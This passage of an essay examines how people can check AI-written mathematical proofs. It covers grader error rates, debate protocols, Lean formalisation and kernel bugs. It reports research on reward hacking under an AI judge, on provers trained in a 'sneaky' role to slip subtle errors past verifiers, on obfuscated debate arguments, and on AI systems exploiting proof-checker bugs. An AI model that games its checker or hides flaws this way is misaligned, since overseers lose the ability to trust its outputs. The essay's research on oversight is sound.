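AI proofs can also contain very few mistakes. Schmitt and colleagues report that models typically add just one false claim or simplifying assumption that makes the problem much easier, and often present it confidently, for example as a consequence of a "well-known result". A checker who misses that error has no other reason to reject the proof, whereas the graders of textbook answers could miss one error and still reject the proof because of another. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that the models knew about their mistakes. Training a model to satisfy a checker could produce well-hidden errors for a different reason.

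Different models sometimes take the same shortcut in a proof. Someone who gets similar proofs from two AI systems may therefore feel reassured even though both contain the same error. The two-judge calculation has a similar problem, except that there the checkers miss the same errors.

Human authors often say when they are stuck, but only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus contained an admission of failure, and one model, o3, wrote all but five of those. AI systems produced such admissions more readily by the time of First Proof. Several of the rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, so referees knew from the start that those proofs had gaps. Others were still presented as full proofs, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's argument about the heat equation.

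If a result is important enough, mathematicians can make up for missing cues by having more people check the proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians could not give every AI proof this much attention.

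### People compared with AI graders

AI systems could take over some of the checking, and most of these projects tested them as graders. In 2025, experts were still the safer choice. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used human graders for all their main results on olympiad proofs because they did not consider AI graders a perfect substitute. In Ma and colleagues' study, the best single model's mark was within one point of the experts' mark 76.5 per cent of the time, while the experts were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time.

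That model, o3, had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and its figure fell to 49.5 per cent without them. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that showing GPT-5 the official solution made no real difference to how well it judged whether a proof was correct. The extra material may mainly help an AI grader award partial marks rather than find errors.

The share of proofs that an AI grader accepts is a poor guide to its reliability. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, passing 72.2 per cent. But it accepted 40 per cent of the proofs that the experts had failed and rejected 12 per cent of those they had passed. These errors partly cancelled out, which kept its pass rate close to the experts'.

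Fang and colleagues used a stricter procedure. Their grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed each answer eight times, and they rejected the answer if any review found a serious error. The table compares this procedure with three of the graders that Gonzalez and colleagues tested, treating the human verdict as correct. Some of the rates are calculated from other figures in the two studies.

| AI grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
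|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, eight reviews | 7% | 22% |

Repeated reviews appear to greatly reduce false acceptances but cause many more false rejections. The comparison is rough because the proofs and grading instructions differed, and Luna is newer than the other models. OpenAI has since released stronger models than any in the table. The 7 per cent is slightly below the olympiad judges' minimum of 8 per cent, but the judges read different proofs, and their real figure could be much higher.

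Dekoninck and colleagues found that most AI models were worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models. For example, o3's verdict matched the human verdict on 77 per cent of its own proofs and on 85 to 88 per cent of proofs by three other models. A model may miss an error when checking a proof for the same reason it made the error when writing it. Using a different model as the checker is safer, although different models can make the same mistakes.

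Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best AI models judge proofs about as well as people. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3 per cent of 292 test proofs, or 90.8 per cent with a majority vote of five attempts. Human judges matched each other on 90.4 per cent. It is reasonable to compare these figures because they all measure agreement with a human judge, but they don't measure accuracy.

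In the earlier example, where every judge misses the same 50 flaws in 1,000 proofs, each judge is wrong about 101 proofs. A grader that never made a mistake would therefore agree with a judge only 89.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the judges agree with each other. Given its score, GPT-5 could be worse than the judges, equally good or better. This problem grows as AI graders improve, because a study that treats human verdicts as correct will mark the AI wrong whenever it finds an error that people missed.

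When human graders and the AI grader disagree about a proof, researchers could find out who is right by asking people to recheck it. Fang and colleagues' procedure called for a third mathematician when the human graders disagreed with each other or were unsure, but not when Luna disagreed with them. When exactly one of Luna's eight reviews objected to an answer, the human graders, who had not seen the objection, found a serious error 30 per cent of the time and accepted the answer 68 per cent of the time. Some of them might have changed their minds if they had read the objection. Castillo-Ramirez read AI models' objections to five published papers and confirmed every objection.

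## What happens when arguments are optimised to convince the checker?

Even if a checker wrongly accepts only 5 per cent of faulty proofs, the proportion of accepted proofs that are correct depends on how many of the candidates were correct and on whether anyone adapted the proofs to convince that checker.

### Choosing among many proofs

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs of difficult statements, and 10 are correct. A checker accepts all 10, along with 5 per cent of the 990 faulty proofs, or about 50. Only about one in six of the roughly 60 accepted proofs is correct.

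The share of accepted proofs that are correct is p / (p + (1 − p)f) if a share p of the candidate proofs is correct and the checker accepts all of those and a share f of the faulty ones. In the table, f is 5 per cent throughout.

| Candidates that are correct | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1 per cent of the candidate proofs are correct, the checker must accept no more than about one in every 1,900 faulty proofs for 95 per cent of the accepted proofs to be correct.

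The faulty proofs that get through contain the flaws that this checker misses, so a second look by the same person may remove few of them. A different checker with the same error rate but independent mistakes would let through two or three of the 50, and 80 per cent of the remaining proofs would be correct. If the new checker missed half of what the old one missed, only 29 per cent would be correct.

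The same problem arises when someone keeps asking an AI system for a proof until the checker accepts one. If the statement is false, every proof of it is faulty. A checker who has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a faulty proof each time has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 20.

The effect can be large with AI graders. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had an open AI model grade 204 proofs of recent competition problems, few of them correct. With two of the three sets of instructions they tried, the grader accepted over 99.8 per cent of the correct proofs, but only 18 and 23 per cent of the proofs it accepted were correct. Stricter instructions raised this to 58 per cent, but the grader then rejected 13 per cent of the correct proofs. Using several AI graders involves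 a similar trade-off. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that accepted proofs are more likely to be correct when the graders must be unanimous, but that a majority vote accepts more of the correct proofs.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

Unlike selection, training changes what the AI system writes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the judge misses a kind of flaw, training can make that flaw more common too. Suppose that in the example above, training raised the share of faulty proofs that the checker accepts from 5 to 50 per cent without producing any more correct proofs. Only 2 per cent of the accepted proofs would then be correct.

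In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether the final answer in each solution was right, without an answer key. As training continued, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking. The team could see the fall only because they had an answer key, which would not exist for proofs of new theorems.

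Human judges are open to the same pressure, since researchers have found that training on human feedback can reward convincing answers that are wrong.

Repeated revision can lead a critic to accept flawed proofs, even without training. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system in which one component writes a proof and a critic reviews the drafts. On one problem, a critic that had seen the revision history accepted drafts at seven stages. A critic without that history rejected all of them, and human referees agreed that the solution was incomplete. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited papers did not prove.

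Training the grader on human verdicts may not solve the problem either. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained their grader on verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23 to 54 per cent. But on problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60 to 63 per cent. They suspect that the grader had mostly learned to recognise bad proof style, such as missing justifications, and had not become much better at judging the mathematics.

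Superficial features of a proof can often predict the human verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejected every proof about a triangle and accepted any other proof only if it contained a row of three dashes. It matched the human verdict on 65 per cent of the corpus's test proofs, because the models that wrote the most correct proofs also tended to separate sections with dashes. A model in training could raise its score from such a grader by adding dashes.

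### Training a model to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the model to write arguments that a weak checker can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored them. Developing the verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power as developing the prover.

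In each round of training, the researchers first used an answer key to train a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover to play two roles. It earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. The researchers added solutions from both roles to the verifier's training for the next round, so a trick that had worked once became less likely to work again.

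The mistakes in the sneaky solutions were obvious at first and became more subtle. In a solution from a later round, two flatmates need enough paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so 3 gallons are enough. The rest of the working is correct, but it uses 4 gallons, so the final cost is wrong.

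To test whether people could check the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid graders 45 seconds to judge each one, and collected 15,983 judgements. They compared the helpful prover with its starting point and with a model trained only to get the right answer. That model's solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), graders made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

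With checkability training, the graders' accuracy improved from round to round, and they ended up about as accurate as they had been on the starting model's solutions, which were easy to check but often wrong. The trade-off was that the model solved only about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correctness.

The graders may also have become worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes over successive rounds of the models' training. This would mean errors that fool a small AI model tend to fool people too. But the evidence comes from a pilot study with ten graders, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

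The main experiment shows that people in a hurry can check some kinds of AI solution much better than others, and that training can influence which kind the AI writes. It is weak evidence about proofs, because every problem had a known numerical answer and a solution counted as correct if its answer was right. The method also depended on the size of the verifier. A verifier ten times smaller made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Nobody knows what size of verifier would best represent a mathematician reading a research proof.

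Later work suggests that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The original solutions were right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten ones 56.9 per cent. A single model trained to do both jobs, roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done, was right 22.3 per cent of the time. The rewritten solutions became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

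### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed a debate in which one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. They hoped that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone would recognise it when the attacking system pointed it out.

In the simplest form of debate analysed in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one side writes out every step of a computation. The other side either accepts the computation or names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If each step combines two earlier values by a simple logical rule, the judge has to read at most log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits. For a computation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and 3 to check it.

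Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem shows how debate could help people check proofs. A good critic would object that his two colour swaps are not always safe together, and show the judge a map on which they fail. The judge would then only need to follow the two swaps on that map, which a patient beginner could do. But mathematicians took 11 years to find such a map, so debate lets the judge be less skilled only if the critic is skilled enough to find the flaw.

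Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic also reduces reward hacking. They trained the same model to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and the weaker AI judge read the criticism before deciding. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained it with the answer key.

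In early experiments, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out in enough detail for a person to check may be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters can instead split a claim into a few smaller claims, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can decide. But this requires the critic to know which smaller claim is false.

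*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious weakness in debates between people on physics questions, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often give an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew that the conclusion was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so the opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, the opponent would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and splitting the claims further leads to the same difficulty. They don't think this particular argument would fool anyone, but they found that the false arguments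 in their physics debates were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

A long dishonest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an honest one, because almost all of its steps are correct. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano add that, even when a debate reached a single small claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about it to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

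*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose one and bet that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing a large error in a probability than a small one.

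In the prime number example, RSA-2048 has exactly one factor between 1 and its square root. The prover divides the numbers in between into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator gives each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true, while maintaining that one of the 100 must be false. A prover who can't locate the factor will nearly always choose a range without one. The estimator's probability is then only one percentage point too low, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

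A dishonest estimator can also treat a correct proof in the same way. It can give each of 100 valid steps a 99 per cent chance of being correct and insist that one of them is wrong. Each estimate is only slightly off, but the claim that the proof contains an error is false. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for correct arguments that are stable, meaning that small chances of error in the parts cannot add up to a large chance of error in the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

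The claim that most studies find a drug effective is stable if two-thirds of them do, because many studies would have to be wrong to reverse it. In that case ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because any one of them could fail. Giving each step a second justification doesn't reduce ρ, because the definition allows both justifications to fail together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may not be stable, and that debaters could instead give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims.

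Their own paper shows how easily a proof can go wrong. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.

A newer protocol lets the critic object that an argument is too fragile. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it. If the claim is false but a dishonest debater says that 66 papers support it, at least a quarter of those 66 do not. A critic who picks one of them at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about a single paper is enough to reverse the result, and the critic's chance can be as low as one in 50. The protocol rejects an argument this fragile, even if it is correct.

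The guarantee for this protocol covers each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. But the same paper proves a limit on debate when it can only ask the human judge questions and use the answers. Finding a flaw then takes at least on the order of ρᵈ questions, where d is the number of times the debaters split the argument. Suppose every step of a 1,000-step proof is necessary, and the debaters split the proof into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again. Here ρ is 10 and d is 3, so the search takes on the order of 1,000 questions, about as many as checking every step. Debate can still save the judge a lot of work on such a proof if the critic already knows where the flaw is.

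### Experiments with human judges

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to judge debates about mathematical proofs, so the nearest evidence concerns other subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants then read a debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. People who instead had a single AI adviser, which might defend either statement, did not improve.

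This is encouraging, but guessing would have given 50 per cent. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Weighted voting among several judges gave a better result, 65.3 per cent.

Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but that results were mixed without this advantage. This is a reason for caution about using debate in mathematics, because someone judging a proof can usually see all of it and lacks skill rather than information.

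Manipulative arguments can also sway the people judging a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles, such as unnecessary jargon, moved people's verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

### What the judge has to get right

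Each of these approaches depends on the person being accurate in a particular way, and researchers have measured little of it.

| Approach | What the person has to do | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting proofs | Reject nearly all the faulty proofs that the AI system produces | How often graders agree, which gives only a minimum error rate |
| Checkability training | Find the same solutions easy to check as a small AI model does | Accuracy on grade-school solutions in 45 seconds |
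| Debate over a single step | Judge correctly any step that the critic chooses | Nothing on steps from proofs |
| Prover-estimator debate and its successor | Judge correctly the last small claim | Nothing on claims from proofs |

The mathematical guarantees for debate treat the human judge as an oracle, whose answer to a small enough question counts as the truth. Real judges make mistakes, and even a very low average error rate might not be good enough. Suppose a judge assesses 99 per cent of individual steps correctly. A correct proof with 500 steps will contain about five that the judge would wrongly reject. If a dishonest critic can predict even one of them, it can win the debate by choosing that step.

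Small steps can be hard to judge in isolation. A judge who saw only the line "therefore M is prime" from the proof that there is no largest prime might reject it, but could accept it after seeing the proof's opening assumption. The debaters can supply missing context, but a dishonest debater has a reason to leave it out.

The closest existing evidence gives some reason for concern. The mathematicians who graded textbook proofs for Fang and colleagues often disagreed about where the first serious error was, and those in Weber's study sometimes accepted a general claim after trying a few examples. But neither group heard arguments for and against a single step, and hearing both sides might have made them more accurate.

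Researchers could test this directly by taking valid and invalid steps from real proofs and having AI debaters select those a judge is likely to get wrong. Undergraduates, doctoral students and specialists could then judge the same steps after reading the arguments on both sides. The results would show how much mathematical training a judge needs when someone else has already identified the step to check.

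## What is left for people to check when a computer verifies the proof?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. This function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. A month before the announcement, Terence Tao had thought that people and AI might be able to prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

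Alpöge released a four-page note and a 17,374,215-line formal proof in Lean, but no ordinary paper. Someone who read a line of the proof every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 24 years. But the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, checked it in a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, in which they express "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

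HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes a record that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published of his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 files without errors and ran the proof through three checkers besides Lean's own kernel. con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds, and nanoda took just under 28 minutes. The third, lean4lean, at first hit a limit on the number of calculation steps in five files, but accepted them once he raised the limit. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors.

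People could confirm the argument without reading it, but they still had to decide whether the theorem in the files was really the Riemann hypothesis, whether the proof assumed anything it shouldn't, and whether they could trust the software.

### Hard to find, easy to check

By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem, is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check the counterexample.

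The conjecture is about maps whose formulas are polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Another polynomial map undoes this one by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if a certain determinant, calculated from the first map's derivatives, has the same non-zero value everywhere. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere.

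A single polynomial map refutes the Jacobian conjecture if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same place, because such a map has no inverse. A reader can check a proposed counterexample by computing the determinant and substituting the two points into the formulas. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

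Both problems went unsolved for decades, but a student could check one solution and nobody could read the other. How hard a result is to find is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The kind of claim matters more. The Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, but a counterexample would be a single zero in the wrong place.

How hard a proof is to check also depends on how it is written. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a much shorter version. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* puts it at 76,000 lines, while HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives about 113,000, including comments and blank lines. At ten seconds a line, a mathematician could read 76,000 lines in about five weeks of full-time work, but would almost certainly miss errors that a kernel would catch. The short version is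 more useful for studying the argument than for finding out whether it is correct.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. A small example shows how the two can differ. The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here are two attempts to write it in Lean:

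```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, p.Prime → (p + 2).Prime
```

The two statements differ by one symbol. The version with ∧, which means "and", correctly states the twin prime conjecture, that for every N there is a larger p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. The version with → only requires a larger p for which, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. That is trivial to prove, because any larger p that isn't prime will do. For N = 100, we can choose p = 102. Since 102 is not prime, the "if" condition fails, and in logic the whole conditional counts as true. A kernel would correctly accept this proof, even though it has nothing to do with twin primes.

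An error can also come from a definition elsewhere in the library. Suppose someone writes instead that, for every N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. With ordinary subtraction, this means that p and q differ by at most 2. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and their subtraction gives 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative. So 101 − 107 is 0, and any two different primes meet the condition if p is the smaller one. A reader has to know how Lean defines subtraction to notice the error.

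Mistakes in definitions can be much cruder. In May 2025 a user of the Lean forum announced a complete formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis (González, 2025, *MENTA v6*). Within minutes, another user pointed to a comment in the code that labelled the zeta function a "stub", a programmer's term for a placeholder. A theorem about a placeholder does not help prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if Lean verifies it.

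Sometimes the original problem is misstated. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI system Aristotle had solved problem 124 on a list of questions by Paul Erdős, and a proof checker confirmed the solution. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the problem had two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Tao explained that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers but left out an important hypothesis in two of them, and that without it the problem follows from a known result. Specialists had overlooked this for years. Aristotle's proof was correct, but Erdős had probably not meant to pose the easier version.

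In the *Annals of Mathematics* papers that Browning and colleagues formalised, missing assumptions made some printed theorems false, but here a missing assumption made a problem easy. An AI system that searches for any valid proof will find the easy version if there is one.

The Riemann hypothesis was a safer case, because other people had already written the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they and others added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including a statement of the hypothesis. Alpöge proved that statement, so he could not have adjusted it to fit his proof. Mathematicians had also used the same definition of the zeta function to prove other theorems, which would have been difficult if the definition were wrong.

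Somebody still had to get the details of the formal statement right. For example, the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the people who defined it in Mathlib had to choose one and make sure the choice didn't affect the hypothesis. Sutherland tested the result by using Alpöge's theorem to derive statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A serious mistake in the formal statement would probably have blocked some of these derivations.

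### How well do people write formal statements?

*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people formalise proofs with and without AI. Seven people who already knew some Lean had to translate the statements and informal proofs of six problems into Lean. They spent one week on three problems without AI and another week on the other three with any AI tools they liked, with the order of the weeks randomised. An experienced Lean user marked each answer, counting it as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

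Access to AI raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 10 to 50). It had no clear effect on speed. People took an estimated seven minutes or so longer per problem with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower.

A proof can be correct but prove the wrong statement, as one answer shows. The problem was to find every whole number x for which 12x leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2. One participant proved that every solution has this form, but not that every number of this form is a solution. The marker noted that the participant had stated and proved the first half correctly, but failed the answer because the second half was missing. The second half matters because "every solution has the form 5n + 2" would also be true if there were no solutions, as is the case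 when the required remainder is 10 instead of 9.

Another problem asked how many ways there are to cover a 2 × 3 board with two dominoes and two single squares. Collins and colleagues say that the mathematics is simple and the difficulty lies in stating the problem in Lean. A person who formalises it also has to decide which coverings count as different. There are 11 if pieces of the same shape are interchangeable, but 44 if every piece is distinct. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer.

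How people used AI seems to have mattered. Five of the seven wrote most of the code themselves and used AI to find lemmas or complete lines. One participant, who had limited experience of Lean and mathematics, relied heavily on AI and got only one problem right in the AI week. The participant spent about an hour on that problem, pasting Lean's error messages into chatbots and the replies back into Lean. This method can eventually produce code that Lean accepts, but Lean gives no error message when a well-formed statement means the wrong thing. However, another participant said that ChatGPT and Gemini were sometimes very good at pointing out mistakes in the participant's formulation of a problem.

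The study has only 42 answers, and one person marked each. It ran between May and August 2025, before coding agents became popular, so it is a poor guide to how much current AI systems would help. Collins and colleagues mention that a few participants got the statement right and the proof wrong, or the reverse, but don't say how many made each mistake. They also asked people to write formal statements, whereas someone checking an AI proof usually has to find the fault in a statement somebody else wrote. People might be worse at this, because the code in front of them already compiles and looks like the right theorem.

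### Comparison tools and hidden assumptions

Software can reduce how much people have to read. For example, according to Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, a tool called SafeVerify checks whether a submitted file proves the theorems that someone has written in a reference file. This catches a submission that changes the theorem or redefines one of its terms. Once people have checked the reference file carefully, they can use it for any number of attempted proofs.

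These tools became important quickly. In May 2025, Rute (2025) proposed an official one on the Lean forum, warning that the existing tools might rely on buggy components. That December, a user on Lean Zulip (2025) hoped that a tool called Comparator would be thoroughly tested before anyone really needed it. By August 2026, Anthropic was calling Comparator the standard validation tool. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib.

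A proof can also assume too much. Lean lets users add axioms, so someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, and Lean would then accept a one-line proof of it. People can catch this by having Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most of Mathlib uses only three standard axioms, and Sutherland found that Alpöge's proof used no others.

Adding an axiom can be legitimate. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's result to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Its formal proof takes three theorems from other mathematicians' work as axioms instead of proving them in Lean. An independent check the next day confirmed that the proof used exactly those three. But Root.cz notes that people still have to check that each axiom matches the published theorem it represents. They have to check an axiom even more carefully than the main statement,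 because a false axiom can make it possible to prove anything.

The list of axioms does not include assumptions in the theorem's statement. A theorem about every prime that is divisible by 4 depends on no unusual axioms, but it is worthless because there are no such primes. In a research paper, the contradictory conditions could be several definitions apart.

### Can people trust the checker?

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had some, but argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different programming language. A presentation by Lean (2026) adds that when two independent kernels disagree, they expose a bug that neither would catch alone.

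Two kernels can still make the same mistake, just as two human readers can. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, gives some idea of how often this happens. It runs 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, many of them designed to cause trouble. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, as did nanoda and lean4lean. But six other checkers, written in five programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof. Their names suggest that some are versions of one another. The programmers may also have learned how a kernel works from the same source, or found the same rule confusing.

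The arena's organisers know which proofs are invalid, so they can count how often a checker accepts one. Researchers have rarely measured this in people. Once developers fix the error that let an invalid proof through, the checker will keep rejecting that proof. But the arena can't include a trick that nobody has thought of.

Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect proof. This is a stronger guarantee than passing tests, but it isn't absolute, because those formal proofs also had to be checked by a checker, and computers can fail for other reasons. Still, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have passed only if every checker used had accepted it.

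The software around a kernel can also cause problems. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so a file that contains a proof can contain other code too. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023) warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the author's files could spoil the verification. The people who checked Alpöge's proof avoided this by exporting the proof as plain data, which can't run code, and giving that to the proof-checking programs.

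Such precautions matter more when an AI system writes the proof. A system that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof has an incentive to exploit any bug, even if nobody intends it to. People can exploit bugs too. In the 2025 discussion on Lean Zulip, one user recalled a proposal to record verified Lean proofs on a blockchain and said others immediately thought of all sorts of ways to cheat.

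### Claims outside mathematics

When people use proof assistants outside pure mathematics, the formal statement is usually harder to get right. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists. If the formal statement requires only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Sorting is a very simple task, but most programs have many requirements that nobody has written down.

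Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how they proved that cryptographic software was correct. They used one set of tools to translate the program's code into Lean and AI systems to write the proofs, which Lean's kernel then checked. They point out that a mistake by the AI therefore can't lead to a false theorem. But the theorem is that the translated code meets a specification people have written. The kernel can't check whether the translation is accurate or whether the specification describes the right behaviour.

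Claims about the physical world leave more to human judgement. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a certain load in a mathematical model, but has to measure the real bridge to find out whether the model fits. Words like "safe" and "fair" raise a different problem, because two people can agree on every fact about a medicine and still disagree about whether it is safe enough. Someone could define "safe" precisely and prove that the medicine meets the definition, but the disagreement would then be about the definition.

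### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

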